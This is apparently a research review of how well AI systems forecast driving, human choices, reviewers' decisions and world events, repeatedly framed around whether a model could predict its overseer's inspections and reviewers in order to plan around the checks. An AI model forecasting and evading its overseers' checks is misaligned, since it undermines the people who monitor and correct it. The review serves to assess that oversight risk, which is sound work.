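Sampling futures, choosing a plan, acting briefly and observing again would work in many settings besides roads, but the accuracy of the forecasts is much more specific to traffic. Road users follow shared rules, and the forecaster's inputs include the lanes and traffic lights that convey the most important ones. A model forecasting an overseer may lack such inputs, because the overseer's rules for deciding what to check may be secret.

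Most drivers also want others to predict them correctly. They signal before turning and slow down visibly at a crossing, because a misunderstanding could injure them too. If a self-driving car misjudges a gap, the driver behind will usually brake and prevent a crash. Yadav and Meisen argue that joint forecasts assume an idealised form of this cooperation and become unreliable when someone behaves unexpectedly. An overseer has no reason to cooperate with a model that is planning around the checks, and may change the checks after learning that the model can predict them.

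The forecasters in Waymo's scaling study are also small and trained only on driving, so their success is weak evidence about whether a general language model could do the same. Waymo uses models that process both images and text to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but finds them too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial reasoning on their own. Neither weakness would matter much for predicting an inspection, which takes place over hours or days and mostly involves written records.

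A shortage of feedback would probably matter. Waymo's simulated car made 300 observations in half a minute, and its forecaster had trained on 447,000 hours of similar situations. A model whose overseer carried out two inspections a week would see about 100 a year, even if it detected every one.

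## Predicting human choices and social outcomes

Forecasters can try to predict a group's average behaviour, one person's next choice in a familiar task, or the course of a person's life over several years. Groups are often easier to predict than their members because individual differences partly cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 customers has a 30% chance of buying a product, and they all decide separately. The number of buyers will usually fall between 270 and 330. For any one customer, the best guess is that they won't buy, which will be wrong 30% of the time. The differences don't cancel out in this way if something affects everyone at once, such as a bad review that all the customers read.

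### One person's next choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest attempt so far to predict individual choices. The researchers transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The tasks include gambles, memory tests and "bandit" games, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything the participant saw, chose and learned about the results. The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the text before it, and named the resulting model Centaur.

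The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and specialised models from psychology, each built for one kind of task, averaged 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but it still left a good deal of human behaviour unpredicted.

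Centaur also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. Its training included bandit games with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-machine game it scored 0.42 (lower is better), against 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a specialised model whose parameters came from a two-machine game. On logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of its training data, Centaur scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92. But a score of 1.65 means it typically gave the participant's answer a probability of only about 19%.

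### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, whereas Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova and colleagues then tested Centaur on a card-sorting task it had not been trained on. Participants have to work out an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, from feedback on their choices, and notice when the rule changes. A model designed for this task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the task itself, it was less accurate than people and stuck to outdated rules more often.

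Their main criticism is that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than simulating the person. In a bandit game where the better machine becomes the worse one after 50 rounds, for example, most players repeat their last choice most of the time, so a forecaster can do well by always predicting a repeat. But a simulated player that follows this rule never switches machines, so it does badly throughout the second half of the game. Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted the choices of a simple simulated learner better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never adapted.

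Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, which they call open-loop simulation, although driving researchers would call it closed-loop. In a bandit game called the horizon task, it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human average of 52.8. Namazova and colleagues ran the same game and examined individual choices. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur failed to reproduce this pattern, so its similar average score doesn't show that it plays the way people do.

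Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it proposes no mechanisms of thought and so models behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on one task without fine-tuning when given information about how the task works. These problems are serious for psychology but much less so for a planner, who can use a correct prediction without being able to explain it. Da Pelo and colleagues' result also suggests that some general models can already predict certain choices without special training.

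The gap between prediction and simulation matters for planning. A model needs only the record so far to predict a reviewer's next decision, but to predict a week of decisions it must also use its own earlier predictions as input. Centaur did worst at this.

### Smaller models and new tasks

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, far more than its familiar tasks require. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same 160 experiments. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on new participants. In one model family, going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved the score by only 0.019, about a tenth of the average gain from fine-tuning. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the last. These results may mean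 the models are close to the limit set by randomness in people's choices, although Oh and Gobet can't rule out that their training method missed something.

Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that weren't in the training data. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely had scores spread almost nine times as widely on these experiments as on the familiar tasks. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat a general 14-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

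Oh and Gobet also removed parts of the transcripts to find out which information the models used. Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse. Replacing what participants saw and were told with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" made the predictions worse than chance, even though the past choices remained. The models had trained on complete transcripts, so a model trained only on past choices might do better. By analogy, a list of an engineer's past verdicts would be much less useful for predicting the next one if it left out the changes the engineer was reviewing.

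The training that turns a language model into an assistant may make it worse at predicting human choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models on about 26 million human responses. The assistant versions predicted the responses less well than the original versions in almost every comparison. The difference was small, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. However, the test measured the probability that a model gave to each response in a transcript, so the result may not apply when an assistant is asked for a forecast.

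### The average effect on a group

In a typical survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and measure the difference between the groups' average answers, called the treatment effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones.

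*Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, the version published in *Nature*, reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that weren't public when its training data ended. The correlation was lower for 15 megastudies covering 606 effects, but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

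Forecasts can correlate highly with results and still get the effect sizes wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with the results. GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two, according to Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study. He also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

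Newer models do much better on effect sizes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered for their experiments and asked how large each effect would be. All the results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 0.8 points.

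Most real effects are also small, so a forecaster who always answers zero does fairly well too. Averaged over the 21 papers, the mean squared error was 0.040 for always answering zero, 0.035 for using the average effect in the other papers and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the experiments. Where Vivalt could subtract this variation, the model's error was 0.015, less than half the 0.032 for the average of other papers. The model's 80% intervals also contained roughly the right share of results. But GPT-6 Astra was only slightly better than the older Opus 4.6, which scored 0.023 on the same 21 papers. Two other newer models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, were no better than Opus 4.6.

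*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports far worse results from two field experiments that encouraged people in Ghana and Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Released models and models tuned on other behavioural data mispredicted vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and direction. Models tuned on pilot data from the trial itself could predict individual decisions only in Sweden, where the questionnaire included questions about attitudes to vaccination. A standard logistic regression on the same questions was about as useful. The models in this paper simulated individual participants, while Vivalt asked directly for the size of the effect, so the method may explain part of the difference in results.

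Models are also worse at predicting how the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. For example, a main effect might be that reviewers reject more changes when they are tired, while an interaction might be that tiredness matters only for long changes.

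Organisations often make decisions in committees, where members talk to one another. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated foreign-policy experiments in which people discussed a decision as equals or advised a leader. The simulated effects went in the same direction as the real ones in five of six comparisons. That is weak evidence, since coin flips would do at least as well about 11% of the time. The original experiments also date from 2022, so their results may have been in the training data of GPT-4o, the main model used in the simulations.

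### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer questions as one particular person would, usually with information about that person in its context. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises two encouraging early studies. One built twins from long interviews with about a thousand people. On a general social survey, the twins matched people's answers 83% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers, compared with 74% for models given only demographic facts. On economic games, the twins' figure was 66%. The other study used *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions, which took an average of 2.4 hours per person. These twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% relative to the people's own consistency.

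Such percentages can be high even if a twin has learned nothing specific to the person it models. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a model that always agrees will be right 90% of the time without being able to tell one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in tests using personality questionnaires, where many models had low average errors because they stayed close to the typical answer. GPT-4 was a partial exception.

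Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people from Toubia and colleagues' survey to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and compared each person's answers with their digital twin's. Accuracy in the table below is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the possible range. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduced differences between people.

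| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a twin with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't solve the problem, and the best setup that Peng and colleagues tried reached 0.23. The twins' group averages were also off by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error one would expect from asking ten people.

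Binz and colleagues' 2026 study found even less benefit from personal information in laboratory tasks. Adding facts such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire scores changed the quality of the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

The answers from Peng and colleagues' digital twins also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer correctly even when the people they imitated did not. A model with the same bias might overestimate how much its reviewers notice.

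### A life over several years

Long-range predictions of individual lives have been disappointing. The best-known test used a study of about 5,000 children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. *Psychological Predictors of Sexual Intimate Partner Violence against Black and Hispanic Women*, which uses data from the same study, reports that interviewers spoke to the parents at the child's birth and again when the child was one, three, five, nine and 15.

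*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports on a contest that used these records, the Fragile Families Challenge. Entrants received thousands of variables about each family, covering the years until the child was nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or an eviction, and whether the child's main caregiver was laid off or took part in job training. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used complex machine-learning methods.

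The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by just 11%, because $\sqrt{1-0.2} \approx 0.89$.

The contest predates current language models, which might make better predictions from the same records. Vivalt cites 2026 work by Chetty and colleagues that used digital twins to predict how people in workforce training would have fared without it. Few plans around an overseer would depend on forecasting someone's life, but a year-long plan might depend on whether a particular reviewer stays in the job. Layoffs were among the outcomes the contest's 160 teams predicted worst.

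### An overseer's staff

A small team may check a particular AI model, and the model's only information about them may come from their work. Averaging over so few people does little to improve a forecast of what the team will do. If three reviewers each independently approve 80% of changes, all three will approve a given change only about 51% of the time.

On the other hand, a narrow role makes a person's routine decisions look more like the repeated tasks on which Centaur did well. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich et al., 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which programmers did tasks such as working out what a piece of code prints or rating its readability. Centaur matched the programmers' answers more closely than Llama did, even though Centaur had trained only on general psychology experiments. But the paper compared overall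 patterns of answers, so its results don't show how well Centaur would predict a particular programmer.

A record of one reviewer's past decisions would give a model limited help in predicting new ones. After 100 decisions by someone who approves 80% of changes, a model could estimate the approval rate with a typical error of about 4 percentage points. If those decisions were split equally among ten kinds of change, the model would have only ten examples of each, and the typical error for each kind would be about 13 points. Even a model that knew the overall rate exactly and predicted an 80% chance of approval every time would have a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50% (lower is better). To do better, it would have to predict which changes the reviewer will reject.

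A reviewer's routine approvals may also reveal little about their rarer decisions, such as whether to open an investigation after a strange alert. Oh and Gobet note that the datasets behind Centaur and its successors do not track individuals across tasks. Peng and colleagues did track people into new tasks, with hundreds of earlier answers from each person, and the correlation there was only 0.20.

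## Forecasting events in the world

A company's rules for checking its AI models can change after a new law, a lawsuit or an accident at a competitor. Most such events happen once, and the relevant information is scattered across news reports, official records and other people's opinions. Researchers usually compare AI forecasts of these events with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Until 2025, language models were clearly less accurate than the best human forecasters. By the summer of 2026, the best systems had improved enough that the main tests no longer showed a statistically significant difference.

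### How a forecasting system works

The most accurate systems put a language model inside a scaffold. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes this as a program that leads the model through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice on when to create subagents. Designs vary, but a system that has to forecast whether a legislature will pass a bill by 31 December might work like this:

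1. Split the question. The bill has to leave its committee, reach a vote and win it. If the model gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 60% and 90%, each on the assumption that the previous step succeeded, the chance of all three is $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.9$, or about 43%.
2. Search. The system writes queries for each part of the question, retrieves recent documents and discards the outdated or irrelevant ones.
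3. Estimate a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases. If 30 of 120 comparable bills passed in the same amount of time, the base rate is 25%. The model then adjusts this for what it has learned about the bill.
4. Produce several forecasts, either with repeated runs of one model or with different models.
5. Combine them, for example by taking the median. If the forecasts are 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 85%, the median is 40%, so a single run that misread a headline does little damage.

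Combining forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel out. If two forecasters say 40% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. The average of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16. The averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the forecasters' scores, though it can be worse than the best forecaster's score.

The company Cassi AI built the system that led the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models make forecasts, and another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

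Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open competition on the forecasting site Metaculus, suggest that a good scaffold noticeably improves a model's forecasts. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search and a standard prompt, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was a regular participant. De Neufville (2026), who works with the company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that Preseen's specialised system came third in the same Cup. The two systems may have used different underlying models, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about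 six months behind the specialised systems.

### ForecastBench

Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench because researchers had no standard set of questions for measuring the accuracy of AI forecasts. It tests models every two weeks on 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

Half of these are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record in a month, and whether the Philippines will have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether hostilities between India and Pakistan will cause at least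 100 uniformed casualties by a given date.

Dataset questions suit language models because answering them well depends on looking up numbers and working out base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about a one-off event, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, considers them in some ways a better test of human-like skill.

In October 2025, superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, the institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning a gap at least as large would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked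 above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched superforecasters in May, and by July a preliminary leaderboard listed 17 entries above them.

A test with few questions can miss a real difference, so these p-values don't prove that the systems are as good as superforecasters. The institute says the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than beating them, and may change as more questions resolve.

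### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, called FutureEval. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that a lucky streak against the professionals can't get a bot onto the team. For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score is

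$$100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and negative scores mean the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score for each season. The last column below converts it into a typical difference in probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
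|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

If the professionals gave 80% to something that then happened, the bots would typically have given it about 65% in the second quarter of 2025 and 79.8% in the summer of 2026. The summer difference is not statistically significant ($p = 0.935$). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be slightly better.

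The best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. Combining forecasts evidently works much better when the weak forecasters are left out.

Bots have also done well in the open Metaculus Cup. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten positions, according to de Neufville. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

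### Are the comparisons fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. Those superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams consistently do better than individuals. Current AI systems have answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges grows less reliable over time. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results do not appear to be public as of early December.

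The difficulty adjustment also makes the published scores easy to misread. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. For market questions, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives the formula as

$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{C + a}\right).$$

Here $C$ is the average Brier score of the market prices, and $a$ is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. In August 2026, $C$ was 0.0769. The superforecasters had $a = -0.0173$ and an index of 75.6, while Cassi's system had $a = -0.0220$ and an index of 76.6.

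In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported index scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. The superforecasters' index then fell by almost five points, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The fall came entirely from $C$, which rose because the questions in the pool had become harder for the markets, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

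FutureEval largely avoids the problem of an outdated human baseline because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same weeks. In the spring season, the professionals could also see and discuss each other's forecasts. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's reports that the professionals have led "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in the spring and summer of 2026. The professionals are a different group from the superforecasters, so FutureEval doesn't show how a team of superforecasters would do today.

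The other main objection is that AI systems may rely on market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench's prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. The model submitted exactly the price it had seen on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus tested whether each of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions added anything to the market price. 442 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

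Access to market prices raises scores a great deal. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored a median of 51.5 on market questions without the prices and 68.1 with them. A forecaster who just submitted the prices would have scored 70.9. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". So access to prices doesn't explain why AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, though it makes both groups look better than they would without it.

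A *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve also suggests that AI forecasters depend on markets. According to Good Judgment, the AI system was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations cited trackers of market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low nineties. Some AI systems may be able to beat markets. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting company who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes him. A system that only copied prices couldn't make such a profit. However, founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it.

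Prediction market prices would be of little use for forecasting an overseer's internal decisions, because no market covers questions like whether a particular engineer will read a log on a given day. A model could still use markets to forecast public events that affect the overseer, such as the passage of a law.

Good Judgment also objects that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, could just as well be dataset questions. Metaculus's questions are all short-term. Those in the spring 2026 season, for example, were due to resolve within about five months. The results are therefore weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead, and Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. The lack of long-range evidence matters less for a model planning around an overseer if the next inspection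 is days or weeks away.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Most questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus ask whether something will happen, not what a particular action would cause. A conditional question asks how likely B is if A happens, and a causal question asks whether A would make B more likely. The answers can differ because something else may influence both A and B.

Alexander illustrates this with an election and the economy. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an economic downturn has already begun. If it has, there is an 80% chance that the opposition wins the election and a 50% chance of a recession next year. If it hasn't, these chances are 30% and 10%. Suppose also that who wins has no effect on the economy.

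A recession then follows 36% of opposition victories but only 16% of government victories, because the opposition tends to win when the economy is already in trouble. Both figures are correct conditional forecasts, but the election result doesn't affect the chance of a recession, which is 26% overall. Voting for the government therefore wouldn't help prevent one.

The difference lies in how the two forecasts weight the possible states of the economy. Let $R$ be a recession, $W$ an opposition victory and $e$ the state of the economy before the election. The conditional forecast is

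$$P(R \mid W) = \sum_e P(e \mid W)\,P(R \mid W, e) = 0.64 \times 0.5 + 0.36 \times 0.1 \approx 0.36,$$

where 0.64 is the share of opposition victories that happen in a downturn. The causal forecast uses the overall chance of a downturn instead:

$$P(R \mid \text{do}(W)) = \sum_e P(e)\,P(R \mid W, e) = 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

The notation $\text{do}(W)$ means that somebody brings about $W$ from outside, regardless of what would normally lead to it.

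An AI model that confused correlation with causation could misread its own records. For example, inspections might often follow large jobs only because both are more common at the end of a quarter. In that case, taking on smaller jobs would not make inspections rarer.

Forecasting companies already treat conditional and causal forecasts as separate products. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use one function for conditions outside their control and another for choices, such as which vendor to pick. Alexander describes how a system could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones, by adding variables such as the earlier state of the economy and comparing cases that differ only in who wins the election. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something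 like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a variable that matters.

There is little evidence on how well AI models answer conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before his November 2026 article and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement. The institute was preparing a new experiment to measure the gap.

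The Forecasting Research Institute has started to use forecasts from AI models. For its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), it asks an ensemble of models every week about the risk of various catastrophes, including how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected.

### Replaying a game with one change

Causal forecasts about the real world are hard to score. If a government introduces a policy, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers can observe both outcomes in a computer game. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations compete for territory and technology, in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran games between computer-controlled players and saved them at turn 60. They gave language models a written report on the state of the game and asked about later turns.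 To test causal forecasts, they copied a saved game, made one change and continued the game from there.

Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models showed small positive average gains on both, but Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly in a separate check. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the wording mentioned a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to more than the conditional wording. They describe these tests as demonstrations, too small to measure how well models forecast the effects of interventions.

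In November, a larger study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), replayed each saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city fell in 300 of the replays, its true chance of falling was about 30%. The researchers could then compare a forecast with the actual probability instead of a single outcome. They tested 24 models, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, so higher settings might improve the forecasts.

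The study tested conditional forecasts in Freeciv by telling the models one true fact about the period after turn 60 and asking the same question again. When the fact should have changed the answer by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average their forecasts were no more accurate than before.

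Most of the models' error was unrelated to the new fact. Their average squared error was 0.119, which corresponds to missing the true probability by about 34 percentage points. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have had an error of 0.015. Using the average from other Freeciv games as the forecast gave an error of 0.064, lower than any of the models'. Part of the models' error was unavoidable, because they hadn't seen those other games and had only a written report, while the replays used the full state of the game.

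Models did better at causal forecasts in a simulated epidemic. Each model received a report with the characteristics of the disease and the number of infections up to day 20 in a population of 5,000, then forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models compared beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable ones were generally more accurate. The models' average error beyond unavoidable randomness was 153 people by day 40 and 191 by day 60. Without vaccination, though, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations that used the same report.

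One likely reason for the better results is that the question stated the vaccine's effect in a sentence, and epidemiology textbooks explain the rest. In Freeciv, the models had to work out how a war or a new technology would affect several rivals. The tests also involved different kinds of forecast, one causal and one conditional, so they don't show which kind is easier. Forecasting how an overseer would respond to a particular action is probably closer to the Freeciv case, unless the model has access to the overseer's written procedures.

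### Long horizons and rare events

Simulations also show that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. In the June study, the average Brier score of nine models on yes-or-no questions about Freeciv rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, then fell slightly to 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average from about 150 turns on.

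Models also tended to be too confident about ranges. If a forecaster gives a quantity a 25% chance of exceeding some level, it should exceed that level about a quarter of the time. In the game used in the November study, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded such levels 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same mistake in forecasts of real measles outbreaks in the United States between 1928 and 1962, where cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the level 82% of the time.

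Sudden collapses cause the opposite error. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses Freeciv questions about quantities such as treasuries and territory, which can change abruptly in a war. In the June study, about half of treasury values 180 to 210 turns ahead fell below a level they should have had only a 10% chance of falling below. According to the full title of *Is Capability a Liability?*, more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most". In the November study, more capable models generally did better, although the relationship was weak for yes-or-no questions in Freeciv.

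Models overestimated the chance of rare events. The November study also used Micropolis, a city-building game with fires, plane crashes and other disasters. On 940 questions about events with a true chance of at most 5%, the true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less.

Some of this apparent overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose nine cities each have a 1% chance of a disaster, a tenth has a 41% chance, and a forecaster can't tell them apart. The correct forecast for every city is then 5%, but it will look five times too high to anyone who examines only the nine safer cities. Forecasts as high as 30% are harder to explain this way. If models made the same mistake about rare inspections, they would expect far more inspections than the overseer carries out.

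## Predicting an opponent who adapts

An overseer may change its checks if a model acts on forecasts of them, whereas a legislature doesn't vote differently because a language model privately gave its bill a 43% chance. Unlike most drivers, the overseer also gains whenever the model predicts it wrongly.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The 1954 results of Grunberg and Modigliani and of Simon show that a correct public forecast can exist, but a forecaster still has to find it. In the earlier traffic example, where announcing $x$ brings out $0.8 - 0.6x$ of the drivers, a service that doesn't know the formula can announce the share that came out the day before. If it first announces 20%, the daily shares are 68%, 39%, 56% and 46%, which approach the correct forecast of 50%.

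Perdomo and three colleagues named this kind of problem performative prediction in 2020, and worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Roughly, the outcome has to move less than the forecast does. The traffic example meets this condition, because raising the forecast by 10 points lowers the traffic by 6. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, with $1.1 - 1.2x$ of them taking the road, 50% would still be the only correct forecast. But if the service started with a forecast of 40%, the share of drivers taking the road would be 62%, then 36%, then 67%, moving further from 50% every day.

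An opponent can react more sharply than any of these drivers. Moving a forecast from 49% to 51% may make the opponent switch from always doing one thing to always doing the other.

### Matching pennies

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the choices are the same and loses a point to them if they differ.

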